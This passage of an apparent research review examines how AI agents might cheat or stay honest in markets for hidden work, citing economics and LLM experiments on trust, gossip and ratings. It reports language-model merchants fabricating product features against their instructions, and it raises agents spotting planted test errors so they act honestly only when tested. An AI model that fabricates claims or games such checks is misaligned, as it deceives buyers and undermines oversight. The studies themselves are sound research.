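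Experts in real markets do face pressure to please customers. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that drivers in California were 30 percent more likely to return to a vehicle emissions inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This discourages inspectors from inventing faults to sell repairs, but it could also encourage them to pass polluting cars. AI agents that audit or review work for the people who pay them could face the same pressure.

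### Making hidden work checkable

Liability had the strongest effect in the experiments with people, and it doesn't require the buyer to understand the work. A code-review agent's operator could agree to pay for any serious flaw that appears within a year. Both sides would need to be able to prove the flaw was there at the time of the review, and the operator would need enough money to pay. Dulleck and colleagues add that outcomes often also depend on what the buyer does. For example, a customer who edits the code after the review may introduce the flaw.

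Liability can also encourage overtreatment when diagnosis is uncertain. An agent that must pay for every missed flaw but not for false alarms will report anything suspicious. The contract would also need to penalise false alarms, or let someone else decide which warnings to act on.

Penalties can be worthwhile even when defects eventually become public. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic estimated that reputation accounted for 8.3 percent of firms' value but left welfare at 26 percent of the best possible level. In the paper's model, a tax on recalls combined with a steady subsidy would achieve the best outcome.

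**Test purchases.** Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, sent a test vehicle to garages on undercover visits. According to Dulleck and colleagues, an earlier version of this research found substantial evidence of undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging. Germany's automobile association also checks garages regularly, and Rasch and Waibel (2015) used its data to study why garages cheat. Garages had a greater incentive to overcharge if they cared little about their reputation or were in financial trouble, and less if they were competent or faced competition. So reputation can have some effect in a credence market, though it did not make these garages honest.

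Software makes test purchases cheap. A buyer could plant five known errors in every file it sends for checking. If an honest check finds each error 90 percent of the time, it will miss all five in only one of every 100,000 files, whereas a sham check will almost always miss them. The buyer would then detect cheating almost every time, which would bring the lowest honest price at *d* = 0.9 back to about 6.56. The buyer could also test for overtreatment by sending a file it knows is clean, since an honest agent should find nothing to fix. These tests fail if the agent can recognise planted errors or test files and behaves honestly only when it sees them.

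A log of computing time, documents opened and tests run could expose an agent that bills for work it never did. But the customer can't tell from the log whether the work was needed or whether the agent did enough. Dulleck and colleagues' results on verifiability suggest that this limitation is serious. They note that having a mechanic put the old parts in the boot of the car doesn't solve the problem, since the parts prove only that the mechanic replaced them.

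A buyer can ask another agent for a second opinion, but that agent needs a reason to be honest too. If it hopes to win the repair job, it may also recommend too much work. To avoid this, the buyer can pay one agent for the diagnosis and bar it from doing the repair. Dulleck and colleagues cite a study by Afendulis and Kessler in which combining diagnosis and treatment raised the cost of treating coronary artery disease. It also improved health outcomes under some conditions, so separating the two has a drawback. Two agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right.

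AI buyers could reduce this problem if they know as much as the sellers. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study in which an average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in other ways, but the gap is consistent with experts overtreating people who know less.

A capable buyer's agent can turn part of a credence good into something it can check. A code reviewer that reports a bug can supply a test that makes the program fail, and the buyer's agent can easily run that test. Such tests make needless repairs harder to sell. They help much less against undertreatment, because no simple test proves that a reviewer has found every bug, and looking for missed ones may take as much work as the original review.

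A buyer can also know the subject without understanding the seller's incentives. GPT-5.1 correctly answered all the comprehension questions about the market, but as a buyer it rejected the safest prices and accepted worse ones. *Why Customers Who 'Already Know What's Wrong' Pay More* describes a field experiment in which repair customers who arrived with their own diagnosis paid more.

The buyer's agent also provides a credence good. A buyer who can't judge a code review may also be unable to judge whether their own agent examined it carefully or simply approved it. Planted errors can test that agent too, but someone on the buyer's side has to know where they are.

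## Restraint that counterparts can see before any dealing

Planted errors expose a sham only after the buyer has ordered the work. The buyer would not need them if it could confirm in advance that the agent cannot deliver a sham. Suppose the buyer can verify that a data-checking agent works inside software that releases the file only after every record has gone through a full set of tests. The buyer can then safely pay 10 at the first meeting, even if the agent has no track record and the two will never deal again. The seller earns 4 from a sale that would not otherwise happen.

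Visible restraint also removes the need for a price premium. When buyers detect one sham in ten, an agent that stays honest only to protect its future business must charge at least 11.56 at *d* = 0.9. An agent that cannot cheat makes a profit at any price above 6. The only such agent can charge close to 12, but once many agents have the same restraint, competition pushes the price towards 6 and most of the gain goes to buyers.

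### Why giving up the chance to cheat can pay

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a self-interested person would choose to be restrained in this way. A "straightforward maximiser" does whatever benefits it most at the moment, so it defects in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people it recognises as having the same disposition and defects against the rest. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other both do better than two straightforward ones.

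The argument depends on how well people can read one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we predict each other well enough to be at least "translucent", though nobody thinks people are fully transparent. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than the others only if their chance of recognising each other is more than 2.5 times their chance of mistaking a straightforward maximiser for one of their own. If they are a tenth of the population, the first chance must be more than 6.5 times the second.

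In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) objects that the argument may apply only to a single person joining a population of simple rule-followers. It is less clear what that person should do if everyone else is also choosing a disposition strategically.

MacIntosh (1989) asks in *Two Gauthiers?* why anyone would keep the disposition to cooperate once it had won the other side's cooperation, since a player who moves second could then drop it and defect. One possible answer is that the disposition is a permanent mechanism, such as a hard-wired trait, that forces the person to cooperate. Another is that it is a new preference for cooperating with like-minded people. MacIntosh favours the second answer, because Gauthier wanted cooperation to be rational and voluntary, and a mechanism would make it neither.

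Either software that blocks sham work or a model trained to value honest work would protect a buyer of data checking, so the agent's honesty doesn't need to be voluntary. The software resembles MacIntosh's mechanism, and the trained model resembles the preference. But if the buyer pays in advance, the restraint has to last until delivery. Proof that it was in place at the time of payment doesn't protect the buyer if the operator can switch it off before delivery.

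The economist Robert Frank applied similar reasoning to human emotions. A blush can embarrass someone by revealing a lie, but Frank (1987) argues in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that being known to blush is a great advantage where people need to trust each other. Guilt can also be an advantage. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), a review of Frank's later book, explains that guilt can stop a person from cheating even when a cold calculation favours it. This gives an existing partner more reason to cooperate, and people who can choose their partners will prefer someone with a conscience.

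Selfish people may then imitate the signs of a conscience. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, note that Frank recognised this problem, and that later theorists expected mimics to copy each successful signal until it became uninformative and a new one replaced it. Buyers of an AI agent's work could inspect agents to expose mimics, but they would stop once mimics became rare, as with paid lookups of past conduct. A few mimics can therefore survive among honest agents.

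### A moral AI among selfish people

Ao and Wu model a population in which people get visible restraint by choosing an AI agent that has it. Each person meets a random stranger once and plays a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are *T* for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Their example values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, respectively.

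Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. The others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit *b* from mutual cooperation. With *b* = 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by exploiting a cooperator. But they still prefer to defect against a defector, so they cooperate only if they think the chance that the other person will cooperate is at least

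(*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*),

which is 1/2 with these numbers. Nobody can see another person's type. If conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, they expect too little cooperation to risk it themselves, and everyone defects.

Ao and Wu then let each person choose between two AI agents. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect as its user wishes. The moral AI is called moral only because it cannot defect, and it needs no values of its own. Before acting, each person sees which AI the other has chosen.

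Selfish people never choose the moral AI, because it would stop them from exploiting others. A conditional cooperator who chooses it gains when the stranger is another conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI. The stranger sees that cooperation is certain and cooperates too, where both would otherwise have defected. If the stranger is selfish, however, the user of the moral AI gets 0 instead of 1. The gains outweigh the losses only if the share of conditional cooperators in the population is above

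(*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *S*),

or 1/6 in the example. When the share is between 1/6 and 1/2, the moral AI therefore creates cooperation that could not otherwise occur.

Some conditional cooperators still keep an unconstrained AI, which lets them cooperate with users of the moral AI and protect themselves against everyone else. Ao and Wu's formulas give the following results:

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
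|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The payoffs leave out the extra benefit *b*. Without the moral AI, everyone in these populations would earn 1. At 40 percent, both groups are better off with it, but selfish people gain far more because they get 5 whenever they meet someone using the AI.

Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher payoff slowly becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators then falls, and those who remain have less reason to use the moral AI because they meet fewer people who will respond to it. The share stops falling at 1/6, when nobody uses the moral AI any more. Without the moral AI, a population that began with 40 percent conditional cooperators would have stayed that way, since everyone would have defected and earned the same.

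Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition may favour unconstrained AI systems, because they can behave responsibly when that is useful and still take other profitable actions. In Ao and Wu's model, the constraint makes the moral AI attractive, but the AI loses its users because selfish people profit from it too.

The model includes no data on how quickly people's preferences respond to such payoffs, or whether they respond at all. It also assumes that both sides can cheat, but a data-checking buyer who pays in advance cannot exploit a restrained seller. If the agent delivered before being paid, the buyer could exploit it.

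### Hidden limits, leaky limits and the right to refuse

In one of Ao and Wu's three variations on the baseline, each person sees the other's AI only some of the time. The moral AI then attracts fewer users, because it wins cooperation only from people who notice it. If people notice it 80 percent of the time, they stop using it when conditional cooperators fall to 21 percent of the population, instead of 17 percent. Selfish people have less restraint to exploit, so more conditional cooperators survive.

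In another version, the moral AI sometimes fails to restrain its user. If it fails 10 percent of the time, people still use it until conditional cooperators drop to 15.5 percent. Others still trust it because it usually works, and its users can sometimes protect themselves by defecting. A small loophole therefore makes the moral AI more attractive to its users, which could give operators a reason to leave one open.

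The third change matters most for a market, where people can usually turn down a deal. Each person can now see the other's AI and refuse to play, in which case both get a fixed payoff *o*, between *S* and *R*. In one possible equilibrium, everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people choose it too, because they would have nobody to exploit if they chose an unconstrained AI. Everyone earns 3, and conditional cooperators no longer decline the moral AI.

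But the right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome. Suppose refusing gives a payoff of 0.5. If more than a sixth of people are conditional cooperators, the baseline equilibrium, in which everyone accepts every match, is still possible. A user of the moral AI accepts an unconstrained counterpart because it may be another conditional cooperator.

Refusal can also lower the payoffs of those who use it. If 10 percent of people are conditional cooperators, then in one equilibrium they all use the moral AI and refuse everyone else. They rarely meet one another, so they earn an average of 0.75. Selfish people mostly meet other selfish people, defect, and earn 0.95. Conditional cooperators accept the lower payoff because they value mutual cooperation for its own sake, but they still become less common.

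Ao and Wu conclude that the long-run result depends on which equilibrium people reach. A marketplace could help by admitting only agents with a verified limit, so that nobody has to rely on others to refuse agents without one. It could also help restrained agents find one another, whereas in the model someone who refuses a match cannot look for another partner.

### Restraint that depends on the counterpart

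The moral AI cooperates with everyone, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates only with those who will cooperate in return. The philosopher Peter Danielson studied this difference with computer programs that could read and run each other before playing a prisoner's dilemma. He favoured a stricter rule, "reciprocal cooperation", under which a program cooperates only if the other would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A reciprocal cooperator therefore exploits a program that cooperates with everyone.

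With the same payoffs as before, the program in each row earns the following against the program in each column:

| | Always cooperates | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained maximiser | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unconditional restraint benefits every counterpart, especially those that defect. If restraint is conditional, a program that always defects gets only 1, and a counterpart must be willing to cooperate to get 3. This gives counterparts a reason to adopt restraint themselves.

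Conditional rules are harder to carry out because each program's move depends on the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how two programs can get stuck in an endless loop, for example if one is written to copy its opponent's move and the other to do the opposite. Danielson's working programs only approximate the ideal rules, and they cannot play against every opponent.

The right to refuse is a simpler form of conditional restraint. An agent that is unable to cheat anyone can still protect itself by turning away counterparts that lack the same limit. Counterparts also have less to verify than they would with an agent that may cheat those it considers dishonest, since that agent could misjudge an honest one.

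### Experts who disclosed their AI's objective

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested the value of disclosure with human participants in a one-round version of Dulleck and colleagues' expert market. Human experts could let Claude 3.5 Sonnet set their prices and treat buyers for them.

In one version, the model always tried to maximise the expert's own payoff. In the other, experts who delegated chose the model's instructions, which could name no objective, the expert's own payoff, fairness, or the total payoff of both sides. All 610 buyers saw the prices and which experts had delegated, but only some saw the model's objective. These are the results without liability or verifiable treatment:

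| Model's objective | Shown to buyers? | Buyers who hired an expert | Total income, as a share of the maximum | Average per buyer | Average per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Expert's own payoff | Yes | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Expert's own payoff | No | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

In a separate experiment with only human experts, 66 percent of buyers hired an expert, and the market reached 61 percent of the maximum income. Delegation therefore improved the market when buyers could see the objectives the experts had chosen, and worsened it when they could not.

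Disclosure also changed which experts buyers chose. The share of customers going to experts whose model maximised the total payoff rose from 20 to 58 percent, while the share going to experts whose model served only the expert fell from 53 to 11 percent. Buyers paid more under the model that maximised the total payoff, at 4 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, compared with 3 and 5 under the model that served only the expert.

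Buyers were still better off at the higher prices. A selfish model that always gives the minor treatment and charges 5 leaves the buyer with an average gain of zero. A model that always solves the problem leaves the buyer with at least 2, even if it charges 8 every time. The higher prices also covered the expert's costs, unlike those of the GPT-5.1 sellers given the same objective in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*.

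Disclosing chosen objectives raised buyers' average income by 1.2 and experts' by only 0.1. Experts earned the most when their model was selfish and buyers did not know it, so they have little reason to disclose a selfish objective voluntarily. When the law required experts to solve the buyer's problem, disclosure did not significantly change total income or how the two sides shared it.

The experts did not know that buyers might see the objective, so the small majority of delegating experts who chose fairness or the total payoff were not simply advertising. Had they known, selfish experts might also have chosen a generous objective to attract customers. This would have done buyers little harm in the experiment, because the model received the objective that buyers saw. In an ordinary market, an operator could announce one objective and give its agent another. Erlei warns that buyers will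 probably dismiss such announcements unless regulation makes them credible.

Even when an agent's stated objective is true, it gives counterparts less assurance than a limit that rules out cheating. In simulations with the same model, telling experts to care about fairness did not ensure honest treatment when buyers could verify which treatment they had received. An objective of maximising the total payoff does not rule out overcharging either, because overcharging leaves the total unchanged.

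### How a counterpart could check a limit

Developers already publish some of the limits on their models. Ao and Wu point out that OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules that neither operators nor users can override, and that Claude's Constitution combines fixed "hard constraints" with behaviour that operators and users can adjust. But a counterpart cannot learn from these documents what instructions the operator has added, or whether the model always follows the published rules.

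The counterpart must also know which model it is dealing with. An agent's identity card may name its provider and version, but Ao and Wu note that the cards used by the A2A protocol do not yet certify limits on behaviour. A counterpart could also guess the model from recognisable traces in its writing style, but imperfectly, and an operator might disguise that style by having another model rewrite the messages.

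An independent certifier could test an agent and vouch for its limits, but the counterpart would also need attestation that the agent still uses the tested configuration.

Inspecting the code worked for Danielson's programs because the code fully determined what they would do. A language model's behaviour is much harder to predict from its weights and instructions. Counterparts can more easily verify limits enforced by the ordinary software around the model, such as a block on spending more than the agent's principal has authorised.

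Counterparts can rely on some limits without inspecting the agent. Ao and Wu compare the moral AI to older ways of making a promise credible, such as posting a bond or placing money with a third party. Once a buyer's agent has put the payment for a data check in escrow, it cannot refuse to pay for honest work, whatever model it runs on, provided the escrow service releases the money correctly.

These limits work best for actions that software can recognise, such as making a payment, delivering a file or running a fixed set of tests. They are less useful when the quality of the work depends on judgement, as in code review.

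## Whether people and language-model buyers reward honest agents

Where no limit can guarantee good work, an honest agent depends on buyers to notice and reward its honesty. They must estimate correctly how honest each agent is, choose agents by that estimate, and pay more for honesty when a riskier agent is cheaper. A buyer may do only some of this, for example by picking the data-checking agent with the best record when prices are equal but otherwise taking the cheapest offer. Price competition then removes the premium that keeps sellers honest.

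### How people learned which partners to trust

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied how 975 people judge and choose partners in a trust game. In each round, a "selector" with 10 points could keep them or give them to one of two candidates, who then received 30 points and decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates the same question and read their answers. In mixed groups, half of the candidates were people and half were GPT-4o bots, which received the rules and a persona but no advice on strategy.

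In the first experiment, the bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for people, and kept their promises more reliably. But when selectors could not see which candidates were bots, they chose bots in 41 percent of rounds and people in 45 percent. They expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from people, because they attributed people's selfishness to bots and the bots' generosity to people. The bots wrote much longer messages, so a selector who always picked the longer message would have chosen a bot in 95 percent of the rounds that included a bot.

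In a second experiment, an icon showed selectors which candidates were bots. This hurt the bots at first. In the first two rounds, selectors chose bots 36 percent of the time and people 53 percent, although they did not expect bots to return less. In the last five of the ten rounds, they chose bots 54 percent of the time and people 39 percent, and they had learned to believe bots' promises and discount people's. In an 18-round version, bots overtook people even without icons, but selectors increasingly kept their points instead of investing them.

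Bots could be chosen more often than people and still earn less. At the average returns in the first experiment, a chosen bot kept about 11 points and a chosen person about 19. If selectors choose bots 54 percent of the time and people 39 percent, the bots together earn 5.9 points per selector in each round, compared with 7.3 for the people. Human candidates in the second experiment responded to losing business by returning less, and their earnings did not fall, though they did fall in the second half of the 18-round version.

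The reward also went to bots as a class, because selectors could not recognise a candidate from an earlier round and so no candidate could build its own record. A bot that kept all 30 points would have hurt the standing of every bot but suffered only a small part of the harm itself. An honest agent would also be unable to build its own reputation in a market where buyers could see only that it was AI.

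Selectors always invested 10 points, so the experiment could not test whether people pay more for a reliable partner. But the postcard dealer earned a premium on eBay, and buyers in Erlei's experiment accepted higher prices from experts with a generous AI, which suggests that people do pay more.

### When a label counts for more than conduct

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested a label that did not predict conduct, unlike the one people learned from in Jiang and colleagues' game. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all 2,234 participants were people, and none knew which label the others saw for them.

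In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.73 a round, about 18 percent less than the £0.88 for players labelled human. They took part in 83.5 percent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 percent for players labelled human. Worse terms within agreements accounted for about 71 percent of the earnings gap. When a player labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

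The gap hardly changed over ten rounds, even though each group kept the same members and labels. It was also about the same size when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person. Principals may therefore get worse terms simply because an AI represents them. But nobody in this game could gain by breaking a promise, so the result does not show that people would ignore an agent's record of honesty. An honest agent may start with worse terms than a person would and have to earn its premium from there.

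Communication can reduce this disadvantage. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot. A single exchange of messages beforehand raised cooperation from 49 to 84 percent, and people who could communicate cooperated with the chatbot as much as with another person. The chatbot followed the rule it had stated and rarely defected first. Each person kept the same partner and could check after each round whether it had kept its promise, which a buyer who hires an agent only once can't do.

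Group labels affect language models too. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested 15 models and found that agents copied the behaviour they had observed and extended it to strangers with the same group label. A partner's individual reputation overrode the label, but only where the model could keep track of that reputation.

*Social Priors* (2026) compared models trained to have prosocial or antisocial tendencies in a trust game. After ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, both kinds sent about $9. After three exchanges in which the partner had exploited others' trust, both sent nothing, but after ten such exchanges the prosocial models sent $4.30, so more evidence of bad conduct did not reliably make them more careful. The prompt's description of the partner also changed how much models sent, even when the partner's record was identical.

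### What language models do with gossip

A buyer that has never met an agent needs information from others. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied whether self-interested language-model agents could provide it. Their main game resembled Nowak and Sigmund's. One agent, the donor, decided whether to give up some of its own payoff to help another, the recipient, and no pair met twice. In one version, the recipient posted a public message about what the donor had done, in a tone that ranged from praise to harsh criticism.

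At the discount factor of 0.99 used here, cooperation is possible in theory only with gossip. The table shows how often agents helped when the game had no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
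| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Each figure is an average of five runs, and the results with gossip varied widely between runs for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen.

Agents that helped everybody would have a 100 percent helping rate even if they could not tell good partners from bad ones. To test whether agents could tell the difference, Zhu and colleagues added one that never helped and never posted messages. The others helped it less as its record of not helping grew. In another test, two agents refused to help anyone, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than these two because they compared the messages with their own experience.

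In these results, agents estimated a partner's conduct and acted on the estimate, even when some reports were false. But the agents kept the same identities throughout, so a cheat could not escape its record by taking a new one. The game also assigned partners and fixed the cost of helping, so agents could withhold help but could not look for a better partner or offer one a higher price.

The reasoning models responded more to incentives than the chat models did. If the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even when agents could gossip, while some chat models kept helping to their own detriment. Reasoning models also mostly criticised agents that refused to help, whereas chat models tended to post neutral comments, which are less useful as warnings.

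When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents already knew that 1 meant good. Even then, several models did worse than they had with full messages. A marketplace that gives buyers' agents only a score may therefore need to explain what behavior earned it.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let agents choose their partners. In their system, RepuNet, each agent writes a short assessment of every partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to stay in contact. Agents can also gossip. Ren and colleagues tested it with groups of 20 GPT-4o Mini agents, some of which started out prosocial and others selfish.

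In an investment game, one agent gave money to another, which promised to share the proceeds but could break its promise. By the end, 98 percent of dealings succeeded when agents had both written assessments and gossip, and 96 percent did with written assessments alone. Only 26 percent succeeded with gossip alone, and 17 percent with neither. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those with bad ones, so GPT-4o Mini could choose partners by reputation when its instructions led it through the steps.

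However, the agents also wrote assessments of their own reputations. This may have encouraged them to behave well even if no one would avoid them for behaving badly, so partner choice may not explain the whole improvement. Gossip was also a poor source of warnings, since about 90 percent of it was positive in a scenario about saving energy. Buyers who rely on such messages would have the same problem as eBay buyers, who saw many compliments and few complaints.

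In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. All six defected when they played only once. Playing repeatedly with the same partner encouraged cooperation, but the effect was much weaker when partners changed each round, even though players could see a new partner's past interactions. Binding contracts and mediators that acted for both sides encouraged cooperation most. Zhu and colleagues' agents may have done better with strangers because gossip included a judgement, whereas agents who see only a history must decide for themselves whether a past defection was justified.

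### When agents know whom to trust but don't use it

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether agents could identify an untrustworthy party and whether they benefited from doing so. Five agents negotiated over matters such as a project's budget and location, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. The same five agents negotiated 20 times. After each negotiation, they read an accurate transcript, scored one another's trustworthiness and carried only the scores into the next.

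The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In groups where two of the four honest parties were hard bargainers, by the fifth negotiation agents scored the saboteur lower than every honest party in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments. The scores alone did little good. The table shows how often negotiations ended in agreement when only one honest party was a hard bargainer and agents chose their own criteria for trust.

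| Trust scores in the prompt | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| The agents' own scores | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| The agents' own scores, with guidance | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| Random scores, with guidance | 55.5% | 33.5% |

The guidance explained what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing deals and voting. Agreement under Grok rose by 23 percentage points when agents had both accurate scores and the guidance. Accurate scores without guidance did not significantly improve agreement under either model, and neither did random scores with guidance.

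Guidance might also have helped agents form better scores, so Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided ones had formed. Agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the scoring method, so the unguided agents already had the information they needed.

Identifying the saboteur more accurately did not guarantee more agreements. In groups with two hard bargainers, Gemini identified the saboteur about 98 percent of the time when it chose its own criteria. Yet its agents reached agreement 47 percent of the time whether they had scores, guided scores or no scores.

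The agents' reasoning suggests why. Some trusted the party proposing a deal but rejected an acceptable offer because they hoped for a better one. Others assumed that the saboteur's vote would block the deal, although the four honest votes were enough to pass it. The agents gave trust some weight, accepting 48 to 60 percent of honest parties' proposals and 15 to 28 percent of the saboteur's. But honest parties still lost many deals that would have benefited everyone except the saboteur.

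An operator that shows its purchasing agent a seller's score should therefore also tell the agent how to use it, such as which sellers to refuse and how much extra to pay a reliable one. The agents in Sarker and colleagues' experiment could not replace the saboteur, so the experiment does not show how well such instructions would work in an open market.

### What AI shoppers will pay for a good rating

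Shopping experiments are the clearest evidence on whether language models pay more for a good record. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. Ratings strongly influenced the models' choices, and when products had the same rating, the models chose mainly by price. People responded much less. A better rating changed their choices by 5 percentage points and a lower price by 9.4 points, while some effects on the models exceeded 90 points.

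Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, estimated what a good rating is worth in money. They showed models a page of eight products and randomly varied each product's price, rating, number of reviews and position. The table shows how much more a seller could charge after each change without becoming less likely to make the sale.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
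|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | About a third | 67% | About a quarter |
| Number of reviews doubles | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| Platform adds an "Overall Pick" tag | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Listing moves from bottom to top row | About double the price | About double the price | 17% |

These premiums are large enough to keep many sellers honest. To have reason to stay honest at *d* = 0.9, a data-checking agent needs to charge 9 percent above cost if buyers always detect shams, and 93 percent above cost if they detect one in ten. If the three models gave ratings and prices the same weight when buying data checks, an honest agent could charge the 93 percent premium with a rating only 0.13 to 0.27 stars higher than that of a rival selling at cost.

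But the models were paying for ratings that the researchers had changed at random. They would presumably pay as much for a forged rating, which costs almost nothing to submit on the blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied. As buyers' agents rely more on ratings, cheats can gain more by faking them.

The models also missed small differences in quality. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 15 percent of the time. Yet with Claude, moving a product to the top row helped it as much as adding a quarter of a star to its rating. Telling models to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to it, so a principal who asks for a good deal may reduce the premium that honest sellers can charge.

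Sellers can also influence AI shoppers with unverified claims. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models pairs of products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Six kinds of wording each won at least 95 percent of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. Some of these claims would be useful if true, but a cheat can add one for free, and it can be worth more than the 9 percent premium that keeps a data-checking agent honest when detection is certain.

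Some buyers' agents choose a seller without comparing records. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents received offers from competing businesses, and every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but in one scenario it accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. An agent that inspects a file before quoting a price could therefore lose the job to one that answers immediately.

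Sellers can make the problem worse by exaggerating. *Toolflation* (2026) simulated a market in which AI sellers rewrote the descriptions of real software tools to compete for AI buyers. With one seller model, the claims went so far beyond the evidence that buyers chose tools by their position in the list, which gave sellers little reason to describe their tools honestly.

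## Whether language-model sellers behave better when ratings are at stake

When buyers pay more to sellers with good ratings, a seller that cheats risks losing future income. This can make an agent more honest only if the agent, or someone who controls it, connects a lost sale to earlier cheating and changes the agent's behavior. A language model may keep writing the same false claims even when it can see its rating falling.

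### Merchants that invented product features

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models that wrote product listings. They built a simulated marketplace from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each merchant saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then chose what to advertise. Buyers preferred listings with more desirable attributes, so a merchant could win sales by falsely calling a jacket waterproof. The researchers counted an added claim as fabricated if the full product record did not support it.

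The merchants ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 percent of the claims they added were false, although their instructions allowed them to mention only attributes the product had. Rewording the instruction as a strict ban, an appeal to ethics or a checklist did not reliably help. A warning about complaints and penalties reduced fabrication to 48 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 43 percent for Gemini, but Gemma stayed at 81 percent and Llama at 72 percent.

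These rates probably exaggerate how hard it is to get honest listings, because the prompts that contained the honesty rule also pushed merchants toward dishonesty. In one version, the researchers told merchants that their only objective was to beat competitors. In another, they told merchants to ignore "generic disclaimers", which a model could take as permission to disregard the honesty rule.

### A penalty based on complaints

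The platform in this market cannot check claims and sees only how many buyers complain. Some misled buyers stay silent, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Each merchant has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which it sees as a rating of up to five stars, and a higher reputation brings more sales. Reputation recovers gradually over time. After a round in which a share *D* of buyers complain, it falls by

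*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

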